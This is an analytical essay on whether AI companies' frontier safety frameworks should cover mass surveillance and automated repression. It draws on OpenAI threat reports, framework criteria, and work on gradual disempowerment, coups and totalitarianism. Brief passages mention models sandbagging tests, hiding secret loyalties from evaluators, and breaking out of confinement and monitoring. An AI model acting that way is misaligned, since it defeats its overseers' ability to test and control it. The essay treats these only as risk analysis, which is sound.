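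| October 2025 | A warning system that compares travel bookings with police records to flag "high-risk" Uyghur-related people | A general written proposal | OpenAI could not verify any government use |
| June 2026 | A system that collects posts by "key persons", analyses their videos and sends alerts | About 500 words on storing and managing data, with nothing on collecting it | The report gives no evidence that it did |

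OpenAI did not find ChatGPT being used for the monitoring itself in any of these cases. In the first, the model most often listed in the code as powering the tool was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta small enough to run on a good home computer. ChatGPT, a closed model, was used for something closer to copywriting and basic programming.

Some users tried to use ChatGPT for investigations. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which answered neither question.

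The most detailed case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish regular reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and other critics. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. The reports described using AI to monitor and profile targets, translate and write. They named DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a narrow system that detects objects in images, and the teams apparently ran such models on their own machines. Other entries described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of making a pro-Taiwan post, and operators who posed as American immigration officials to threaten a dissident.

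OpenAI's investigators found online traces of several of these operations, including a fake obituary for a living activist. They could not confirm which models the teams had used or what had happened offline. The user was also writing for superiors and so had a reason to exaggerate. Ben Nimmo, who leads these investigations, nevertheless described the operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", quoted in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

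One episode offers rare evidence of what a refusal achieves. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The police had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, though nobody knows whether the campaign went as well as it would have with it.

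OpenAI can only report on accounts it has caught, and it calls its 2025 sample a limited snapshot. An agency that runs DeepSeek on its own servers does not appear in the data. The users who do appear were willing to share police reports with an American company, so the sample probably leaves out the most careful people in Chinese state security. OpenAI also competes with the makers of the Chinese models and presents its bans as part of a case for "democratic AI". The cases may not be typical, though none of this is a reason to disbelieve them.

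### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Democracies disclose more about the AI they use, and their courts can make officials testify. In March 2025, American officials told reporters that the State Department would use AI to search the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas, and would cancel visas on that basis. That summer, academics' associations took the government to trial over its efforts to deport pro-Palestinian students and scholars. An immigration official testified that a team of analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from a private website that profiles critics of Israel, and had written reports on about 200. In this part of the operation, at least, people rather than AI seem to have done the review. The judge ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the constitutional right to free speech.

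Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, uses both narrow AI and language models. Its officers use an app, Mobile Fortify, to compare a photograph of someone's face with government databases. The agency also uses a tool from the data company Palantir to summarise and translate tips from the public. The tool runs on commercially available language models, according to a list of AI uses that the Department of Homeland Security published in January 2026. Summarising and translating are ordinary AI capabilities, but here they help an enforcement agency process reports about people. The list does not include how many arrests followed from a summary, or how many tips would have gone unread without the tool.

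### How much frontier models add

China's police were tracking faces and phones long before ChatGPT existed, so a sceptic could conclude that frontier models add little to repression. Ryan and colleagues come close to this view when they write that AI's threats in the Chinese justice system are "of a greater degree, not type". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found that malicious users were adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. The security news site CyberScoop interpreted OpenAI's February 2026 report similarly.

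The evidence so far mostly supports the sceptic on closed frontier models. The only estimate of an effect on unrest is for face recognition. Where users named the language models that did the monitoring, the models were open-weight, and one was tiny by current standards. If OpenAI had banned all of these accounts on their first day, their owners would have lost only its help with writing sales pitches.

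Language models in general could still add a lot. The harm from mass surveillance depends largely on how many people a government can watch, so a difference in degree can account for most of it. At the salaries in the Chinese job advertisements, the 14,000 readers in the earlier city example would cost between $200,000 and $400,000 a day, compared with $200 for a cheap model. The provincial teams in OpenAI's report still employed hundreds of people, which suggests that labour still limits what they can do.

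The face-recognition study also suggests that new tools can make a difference even in a state that is already repressive. The Chinese police had informers, cameras and prisons before they bought the software, and unrest still seems to have fallen where they bought more of it. Language models are a different technology, so their effect might be smaller, or it might be larger because they can process everything people write.

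Better models could help Chinese censors most with satire and minority languages, where their current models fail. A frontier model that was good at both would give the censors a capability they can't easily get elsewhere, at least until an open-weight model matched it. This is one part of surveillance where a company could learn something useful by testing the model itself.

OpenAI's cases don't establish how much its models could add, because ChatGPT's safeguards were on. ChatGPT provided nothing on data collection in response to the request about "key persons", but it may have been trained to refuse rather than unable to help. When OpenAI assessed biological risk, it avoided this problem by testing a version that did not refuse.

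A study of language models like Beraja and colleagues' study of face recognition would help more than further anecdotes. Researchers would need to know when each police force began using a model, then compare how protests, detentions or prosecutions changed in places that adopted one early and places that adopted one late. Beraja and colleagues could date the adoption of face recognition because the police had to buy it, and the purchases were recorded in a public database. But a police force can download DeepSeek for free, and may leave no such record.

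## How companies choose the risks that get a threshold

None of the largest American AI companies has set a threshold for mass surveillance or automated repression. The table shows which risks their frameworks cover, how much potential harm brings a risk into scope, and where each company deals with other risks. The entries come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and, for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 summary of its members' practice. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

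| Framework | Risk areas with thresholds | Severity bar | Where other harms go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Other safety work, including rules on model behaviour and product use |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No number; examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems | Usage policy and research on societal impacts |
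| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment | "Severe", with no number; a lower tier for "significant" harm in some areas | Google's wider responsibility and safety practices |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (2025) | Each covers at least two of CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour | No shared number; roughly, severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage | Broader risk-management policies |

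Companies set very different bars for severity. In its 2025 framework, Elon Musk's xAI said it focused on weapons and cyberattacks that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's financial bar is at least a hundred times higher. The risk areas differ less. The 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and large-scale persuasion, which is close to Google's list. METR describes the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere as focusing on domain-specific risks, meaning those that arise in a particular field of use.

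All of these lists can change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing its framework too. OpenAI still applied the 2025 thresholds when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, a decision it explains in *Path to Astra*.

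### The selection rules

OpenAI gives a capability thresholds if the risk it creates meets all of five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal route by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model reaches the severity bar.
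- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of risks that suit a framework. First, the model must add risk beyond what a search engine or similar tool already provides. Second, the possible harm must be severe and large in scale, because companies should match their effort to the danger, as the nuclear and financial industries do. Third, there must be a credible route to the harm. An unlikely disaster can qualify, but developers have little historical evidence to go on and have to avoid becoming too speculative. Fourth, the harm may be sudden or irreversible. Developers have to prepare in advance for a harm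 that comes without warning, because they will have no time to react.

Anthropic's rules are looser. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic prioritizes threats that are highly likely and could do great damage, and in which AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies. It ranks an attack lower if such attacks have been rare or have done little damage in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether the threat would come with early warning signs.

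Google says less about how it chooses. It considers a wide range of risks and picked its four areas because early research suggested that serious harm was most likely there. It then identifies the main routes to severe harm in each area and sets the threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

These rules have made companies leave out risks that they take seriously. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet in 2025 it removed the thresholds for both. It explained that the essential nuclear knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Surveillance is another serious subject without a threshold, but OpenAI has published no comparable assessment of it in the framework.

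### Mass surveillance under OpenAI's five criteria

In one plausible route to harm, a government intercepts a population's messages, a language model sorts the senders by political opinion, and the police detain the people at the top of the list. Police in Xinjiang have already used an ordinary database to choose people to detain. OpenAI does not require such a precedent, since it accepts that a new kind of risk may need strong safeguards before it has harmed anyone.

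OpenAI's criterion that frontier AI must enable the harm can be read in two ways. If "frontier" means the most capable models of the day, most text surveillance fails the criterion, because a small, cheap model can do the reading. Surveillance passes only where a strong model makes a real difference, as it might in carrying out a whole investigation or following conversations in Uyghur. If the comparison is with a world that has no advanced AI, surveillance passes easily.

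#### Whether anyone could measure it

Researchers can measure many of the relevant skills. Lermen and colleagues measured how many people a system could match to their pseudonymous accounts at a given error rate, and a company could run similar tests on sarcasm or coded language. But OpenAI also requires the tests to closely track the potential for severe harm, and a model's score is a rather poor measure of that potential when the harm depends mostly on who holds the data and commands the police.

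Biological risk depends more on how capable a model is than surveillance risk does. A model can give a novice some of the knowledge and practical skill needed to make a virus. A security service that wants to read everyone's messages doesn't have enough people to read them, and almost any current model can do that reading.

A useful threshold also has to separate some models from others. Suppose OpenAI set one at the ability to summarise and classify intercepted messages. Every model it sells, including the cheapest, would meet it, and the company would have to put special safeguards on all of them or ignore the threshold. I think this is the best reason not to have a capability threshold for surveillance in general.

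The existing thresholds have similar problems, to a lesser degree. OpenAI had to rely on judgment to rate ChatGPT agent High. Anthropic now admits that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks for a convincing overall argument instead. Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. Companies have kept thresholds for risks they measure badly, so poor measurement can't be a sufficient reason to leave a risk out.

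A company could also set a narrower threshold for tasks that today's models do poorly. It could test whether a model monitors conversations in Tibetan as accurately as in English, or whether it can identify pseudonymous writers who are careful about what they reveal. Either ability would expand what a government could do. But the threshold would not cover the larger part of the problem, which is the use of abilities that models already have.

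OpenAI's framework lists five Research Categories for risks that the company can't yet measure: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks, and to publish summaries where feasible. A Research Category must still have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and that requirement is an obstacle to including surveillance.

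#### Whether it is severe enough

OpenAI's definition gives no weight to lost liberty. If a government read the messages of 50 million people and frightened them all out of organising an opposition, this would count as harm only if it led to deaths, grave injuries or economic damage.

The size of the harm doesn't explain this. A disaster that kills 5,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years takes away 200,000 years of life. A government that imprisons a million people for a year each does equal harm if a year in prison is one-fifth as bad as losing a year of life. Someone might reasonably choose a different fraction, but OpenAI's definition in effect sets it at zero for any prisoner who comes out without a grave injury.

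Automated repression could still count as severe harm if it involved killing and torture. In the twentieth century, governments used paper files and informers to kill far more than a few thousand of their own citizens. OpenAI requires only one plausible threat model that leads to severe harm, so a scenario in which AI selects people for execution would be enough. The criterion excludes mass surveillance on its own, but probably not surveillance as a step towards mass killing.

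OpenAI's choice to count deaths and money is fairly conventional. The Frontier Model Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. FEMA, the American emergency agency, has a broader definition that includes extraordinary disruption to "national morale, and/or government functions". But governments wrote both definitions to plan for emergencies and had little reason to include what a government might do to its own citizens, so the definitions are a poor guide to the severity of repression.

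Anthropic leaves more room for political harm. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and its threshold for automated research covers fast progress that could disrupt the global balance of power. In its February report, it adds that such research could upset the balance of power within nations as well as between them. A government that can identify all of its critics has also changed the balance of power within a nation. Anthropic might answer that automated research could shift power much faster and in many countries at once. That distinction is reasonable, but it is about scale and speed rather than the kind of harm.

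#### Whether it is new

Governments have long read people's letters, but AI surveillance may still meet the net-new criterion, because OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost. In the earlier city example, a cheap model did for $200 a day what would cost $5.6 million with human readers.

The language models that existed in 2021 are a better comparison than human readers. OpenAI's largest public model at the time, GPT-3, cost $60 per million tokens. Reading the city's messages with it would have cost $120,000 a day, 600 times the current figure, with much worse results. A rich government could have paid that for one city, but a county police force could not. This difference matters because the criterion also covers outcomes that are new for a particular kind of attacker.

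Whether a harm counts as new depends heavily on how someone describes it. "A state persecutes a minority" is not new, since China did so in Xinjiang without frontier AI, but "a small team reads and ranks every message in a country" is. Biological risks qualify as new in the same way. Terrorists used chemical and biological weapons long before language models existed, and the new element in OpenAI's threat model is that the attacker could be a novice.

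When companies choose which risks get a threshold, they tend to compare their models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. Google uses a world without generative AI in its thresholds for misuse, and Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 in its threshold for novel weapons. Critics could object that any single company adds almost nothing, because a government that loses access to one cheap model can use another. That objection applies to the choice of safeguards, not the choice of risks.

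Companies consider competitors' models later, when they decide on releases and safeguards. Google may accept more risk from a release if similar models are already public with few protections. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if the reduction does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI treated surveillance this way, the existence of DeepSeek and Llama might justify weak safeguards, though the company would still have to acknowledge the reduction publicly.

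Each kind of comparison has a weakness, which is a reason to use both. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful developer when others are less careful, while a moving one can lead to "risk creep", in which each release looks harmless beside the last. Surveillance is a clear case of risk creep. Price cuts and new models together made it cheap to read a population's messages, though no single one did so alone.

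#### Whether it is sudden or permanent

Surveillance is not instantaneous, because a government has to obtain the data, build the system and act on the results, which may take years. It would therefore have to qualify as irremediable, and whether it does depends on its effects. The United States ended its bulk collection of phone records, so a surveillance programme can be reversible where courts, journalists and legislators still function. But if surveillance destroys the opposition that might have ended it, the harm could be permanent.

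OpenAI's criterion requires a harm to be either sudden or irreversible, so surveillance could meet it despite its slow pace. Whether it does depends on how often political harm becomes irreversible and how anyone would know in advance.

#### Anthropic's rules applied to the same case

Surveillance would meet Anthropic's historical test more easily than OpenAI's severity criterion. Repression has been common and has killed millions, while terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and most have killed few people. If Anthropic relied only on history, it would rank repression well above bioterrorism. It ranks biological weapons high because it has specific reasons to expect AI to make attacks easier, which its rules allow it to consider.

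Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damage, multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding the results:

expected damage = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + …

A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people gives 10,000 expected deaths a year. A 50% chance that AI leads some government to imprison an extra million people for a year gives half a million expected years in prison, equivalent to 2,500 deaths at the exchange rate used above. I made up all of these inputs, so the totals don't show which risk is greater. But the example shows why a likely harm can deserve attention even when its worst case is much less bad than a pandemic.

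Anthropic counts only what AI adds to background conditions, so the harder question under its rules is how much of the repression AI would cause. A government that imprisons a million people usually has other ways to find them. The study of face recognition in China suggests that better tools can make a difference even for such a government, but nobody has a comparable estimate for language models.

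### Cyberattacks as a comparison

Like cheap surveillance, the harm covered by OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is an old one that AI lets people commit more often. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which it can do by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. OpenAI associates this level with a greater volume of existing kinds of attack, and reserves Critical for something qualitatively new.

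A parallel threshold for surveillance is easy to write. A model would reach High if it removed existing bottlenecks to monitoring a population, for example by automatically reading messages, linking them to people and ranking the results. Current models probably meet that description already.

OpenAI also applies its severity bar rather loosely to the risks it does track. For High in cybersecurity, it says more attacks may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, but it doesn't estimate deaths or damage. In self-improvement, a model reaches High when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This harms nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks it because faster AI research could eventually lead to models that people can't control. Reading everyone's messages could lead to mass detention in fewer steps.

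There are still good reasons to treat cyberattacks differently. Breaking into well-defended systems used to take rare skills, so a model's strength makes a large difference. If a company delays a model that can find new security flaws, software makers have time to repair them. A delay of a few months would do little to protect people whose messages the government already holds, particularly when older models can read them.

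OpenAI notes that a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might break through the systems that confine and monitor it. The company would then have trouble controlling all the other risks. This is a strong argument for giving cybersecurity a threshold, and there is no equivalent argument for surveillance.

Hacking is a crime in most countries, while surveillance may be lawful where it takes place. This legal difference is less persuasive than it seems, because frameworks already treat some governments as dangerous users. Anthropic's (2026) history of its policy describes a threshold, added in March 2025, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The current policy recommends that developers guard against users backed by the most powerful states if their models can automate research. A company can therefore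 plan for misuse by a government, though it may find this more awkward when the government is a customer rather than a foreign adversary.

Together, these differences justify a separate kind of rule for surveillance, with its own trigger and safeguards. They don't show that surveillance matters less, and they give little support for a severity threshold below which nobody needs to assess the risk.

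Companies don't agree about cyberattacks either. Anthropic's current policy has no cybersecurity threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it odd that the company's August report excluded cyber risks from its core threat models, while accepting that one could argue they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Yet Anthropic's separate proposal for regulation includes offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks that developers should have to prioritise. This inconsistency makes it harder to treat the omission of surveillance as the result of a precise method.

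### The case for a narrow scope

The companies' best general argument is that a framework works because it covers only a few risks. Anthropic believes that extra attention to a few risks will produce more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". It also expects some of those safeguards to be useful elsewhere.

ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards took a lot of work, and if OpenAI had to do as much for surveillance, discrimination, fraud and job losses, it might do all of it badly. A company might also weaken its framework's requirements in order to add more risks. Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause unconditionally, and a company that won't make that promise for biological weapons is very unlikely to make it for translation software.

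But this argument limits the number of risks without determining which ones belong on the list. It supports replacing a weaker candidate with surveillance as much as it supports leaving surveillance out. The limit is also not very tight, since OpenAI has five Research Categories and Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. Studying surveillance in the same way would take far fewer resources than a full set of safeguards.

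Anthropic's point about reusable safeguards is stronger than it looks. A company that builds a classifier to detect questions about biological viruses can use what it learns to build one for cyberattacks. That experience would help much less with surveillance, because the requests look ordinary. The company would need to investigate its customers and their data instead, and would have to build most of that process from scratch, although the work might also benefit other safeguards that depend on knowing the customer.

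The Frontier Model Forum also argues that countries generally agree about the risks in the frameworks. International law already covers some of them, whereas cultural differences may affect how people see other AI risks. This agreement helps companies, because refusing to help make nerve gas won't offend any government they want to deal with. But a company that decides how much surveillance is too much has to judge laws and security needs in dozens of countries, with no democratic mandate to do so.

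However, governments agree about surveillance more than this suggests. Most countries, including the United States, have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. China has signed but not ratified it. Governments disagree mainly about what counts as arbitrary. There is much less international agreement about some of the harms that companies do track. No treaty restricts AI self-improvement, and the Forum describes risks from autonomous AI as entirely novel, without established ways to assess them.

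Requiring agreement also gives a veto to governments that cause the harm, since those that monitor their critics have every reason to deny wrongdoing. A company could instead adopt a narrower rule that most people would accept, such as refusing to help identify people to be punished for their religion. That would leave many hard cases about policing and intelligence undecided, but biological thresholds leave hard cases in medical research too.

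The argument from speed is more convincing. If a pathogen escapes or an attacker shuts down a power grid, a company can't undo the damage by withdrawing the model, so it has to test the model and build safeguards beforehand. With a slower harm, it can watch how people use the model, ban the worst users and change its rules as it learns. Thresholds set in advance take a lot of work and are sometimes wrong, so it makes sense to save them for cases where reacting would be too late.

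This defence depends on someone noticing the slow harm in time. Surveillance programmes are usually secret, as the NSA's collection of phone records was for years. Anthropic's own rules favour prevention where early warning signs are hard to get, as they probably are for a secret programme. The company can monitor only the governments that use its servers.

A slow harm also needs a set point at which someone will act. Otherwise a company can conclude that each small expansion of a surveillance system differs little from the last. A framework avoids this for biological weapons by setting the trigger before the company has a product to launch or a customer to lose. Setting a trigger in advance could also help with surveillance, even if it had to be based on something other than the model's ability.

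The defence of narrow scope therefore explains why companies should not treat a general ability to read and classify text like an ability to help make a virus, because a threshold on reading and classifying text would restrict nearly everyone and stop almost no government. But it does not explain why OpenAI should leave imprisonment and the loss of political freedom out of its definition of severe harm. OpenAI could change that definition without adding a threshold. It would then have to assess surveillance on the other four criteria and publish its reasons, as it did for nuclear weapons.

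## Whether slow and cumulative harm can be catastrophic

A severity threshold measured in deaths or dollars suits a catastrophe that happens on a particular day. Many philosophers who study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or declines beyond recovery, also think of catastrophe this way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of Toby Ord, who uses the word for "a single decisive event" and excludes a series of events that are bad only when added together. By that definition, mass surveillance can't be a catastrophe, however much harm it adds up to.

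Some writers who reject this standard think small harms could accumulate until society collapses. Others think a government could become so secure in power that nobody could ever remove it.

### How small harms could lead to a collapse

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of existential risk from AI "decisive" and proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so problems in one spread to the others. AI can disrupt several of them at once through disinformation, job losses, hacking and surveillance, and these problems make each other worse. For instance, when a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Each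 round leaves society less able to correct itself, until a shock it would once have absorbed brings it down. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers are wrong to study social and existential risks separately, since social risks can grow into existential ones.

A scenario set in 2040 illustrates how slow, cumulative harm could become catastrophic. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news has made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

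Surveillance is only a contributing factor in this scenario. The trigger is a cyberattack, a risk for which OpenAI and Google already have thresholds, so a company could accept the whole argument and conclude that it should work harder on cybersecurity. The scenario also depends on surveillance making a society fragile by destroying trust, but many dictators have used surveillance to make their rule more stable.

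Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are permanent. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that would detect when the harms approach a critical threshold. The paper does not say where such thresholds lie, which a company would need to know when deciding whether to release a model.

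Liu, Lauta and Maas's approach in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) fits surveillance better. They object to tracing every existential risk to a single origin and one concrete route to harm. Like disaster researchers, they consider a hazard together with people's vulnerability and exposure to it. An earthquake, for example, does much less damage where the buildings are sound.

With surveillance, the hazard is a government that wants to persecute people, and the vulnerability is an existing system for finding them. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept careful population registers for routine administration, which included each person's religion. After the invasion of 1940, the German occupiers used the registers to find Jews. They killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, a much larger share than in France or Belgium, and historians cite the registers as one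 of several reasons for the difference. Counting victims in 1939 would not have revealed this danger, because the registers had not yet hurt anyone.

### States that no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that need not involve collapse. They argue that governments treat people tolerably well partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits provided most government revenue, other countries would come to resemble these oil states.

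The same reasoning applies to force. A government can't antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or the part of the population they come from. AI could weaken this check by replacing officers who might refuse orders, and could also help the government stop unrest before it spread. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments and companies that keep people in these roles would fall behind those that don't.

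In the milder version of this future, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve, while citizens gradually lose their influence over what the government does. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not cover this stage, because deaths would, if anything, have fallen and the economy would have grown.

Most of the argument depends on AI that can do nearly all paid work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The part about surveillance doesn't need that assumption, because existing models can read a population's messages. But that part alone supports a weaker conclusion, because a state that can watch everyone still needs people to grow food, pay taxes and drive police vans, so citizens keep considerable leverage.

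*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, as society adopts AI. A framework under which a company makes its main decisions before releasing a model is poorly suited to that work.

### What a coup would need

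Preparation for a coup can be gradual, even though the coup itself is sudden. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and they describe three ways AI could remove that requirement. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole use of systems that surpass the best human experts in planning, weapons design and cyberattacks.

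All three depend mainly on advanced AI. Replacing an army takes machines that can fight. A secret loyalty is dangerous only if the model can conceal it during testing and institutions then trust the model with something important. Exclusive access gives a group an advantage only if its model is much better than everyone else's, and ordinary capabilities are by definition ones everyone else has.

Ordinary capabilities could still help someone prepare a coup. A president who plans to stay in office illegally needs to know which generals, judges and editors will object, and a cheap model with access to their messages could produce a useful list. After the coup, the same system could look for people organising a general strike.

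But lists aren't enough without people who will obey orders to act on them, and text-reading software can't provide that obedience. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, they had ample surveillance because the head of the KGB, the state's security service, was one of the plotters. They still failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, and the special forces would not storm the parliament building where he was. The coup collapsed within three days.

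A threshold aimed at coups would therefore look much like the existing ones. Companies would test for superhuman planning and hidden loyalties, and add safeguards when a model reached a certain level. This would do very little about surveillance with cheap models.

### The argument that nobody could undo the harm

The economist Bryan Caplan supplied much of the case for treating repression as a global catastrophe. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he notes that brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power. They used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A government that only wanted to stay in power could therefore kill far fewer people, and a severity threshold based on deaths might miss it.

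The main totalitarian governments of that century didn't last very long. In extracts from his chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether their short duration was inherent or accidental. He argues that if future dictators could learn to prolong their rule indefinitely, totalitarianism would be among the most important risks to prevent. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, arrives at less than 1% in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

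Applied to AI surveillance, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI surveillance can make organised opposition impossible.
2. A government that faces no organised opposition can last indefinitely.
3. So the harm may be irremediable, even though it is not instantaneous.

If this is sound, surveillance meets OpenAI's last criterion despite its slowness.

#### Whether surveillance can prevent opposition

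A government may need to arrest only a few people to prevent a protest. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained the revolutions of 1989 by supposing that each person will protest openly once enough others do. If, in a group of 100 people, one will march alone, another will march if one other person does, another if two others do, and so on up to 99, all of them end up marching. But if the police detain the person who needs only one companion, the first marcher stays alone, because everyone else needs at least two.

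Real crowds are less fragile, since many people are about equally brave and an arrest can make others angry enough to join. But the people who act first have often complained in writing beforehand, so they are among the easiest for a language model to find.

East Germany is the obvious counterexample. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

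AI could have helped the Stasi read its backlog of files, but the Stasi already knew who the Leipzig organisers were and had reported on the public mood. The demonstrations were also predictable, since they took place every Monday. The government was unwilling to shoot the demonstrators, and the Soviet Union, whose tanks had put down an uprising in 1953, kept its troops in their barracks. However, surveillance probably helped prevent another mass revolt in the 36 years between 1953 and 1989, and better surveillance might have helped more.

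Kuran's account also suggests a limit on what AI can learn. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, which is why the revolutions surprised almost everyone, including the rulers. A model that reads every message can learn only from what people dare to write, and they will write less as the system becomes better known.

"Impossible" is therefore too strong. Face recognition in China seems to have reduced unrest without coming close to ending it, so the rest of the argument can assume only that surveillance makes opposition rarer and smaller.

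#### Whether a government without opposition lasts

80,000 Hours lists three ways dictatorships end: defeat by other countries, resistance at home, and succession, when a new leader loosens or loses control. Foreign armies removed the Nazis, Mussolini and the Khmer Rouge. Caplan (2010) attributes the Soviet collapse to succession, arguing that the regime was most stable under Stalin, when it was killing millions, and fell because Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep it going.

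Nobody can test what a more ruthless leader would have achieved with the Soviet economy of 1989. But Gorbachev's role is a serious problem for the claim that surveillance keeps a regime in place, because he was at the top of the system. Surveillance can help a dictator watch rivals, but it can't stop the dictator from changing his own mind.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If a government has the same chance of falling every year, the number of years it lasts on average is

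1 / (w + r + s)

where w, r and s are the yearly chances that war, resistance and succession will end it. Suppose they are equal and add up to 2%, which gives an average of 50 years. If surveillance removed the risk from resistance entirely and left the others alone, the total would fall to 1.33% and the average would rise to 75 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the government would need to get the total below 0.07%, which means removing more than 95% of the original risk.

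The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Surveillance alone could add decades to a dictatorship. To last for millennia, a government would also have to solve the problems of war and succession. Caplan thinks contact with freer countries makes succession harder, because a state that wants to keep up with its rivals has to expose its future leaders to them. A world government would not have this problem. 80,000 Hours suggests that a state with far better AI than its rivals could dominate them, and that a dictator could leave an AI system in charge with instructions never to change course. Both would require far more capable AI than reading text messages does.

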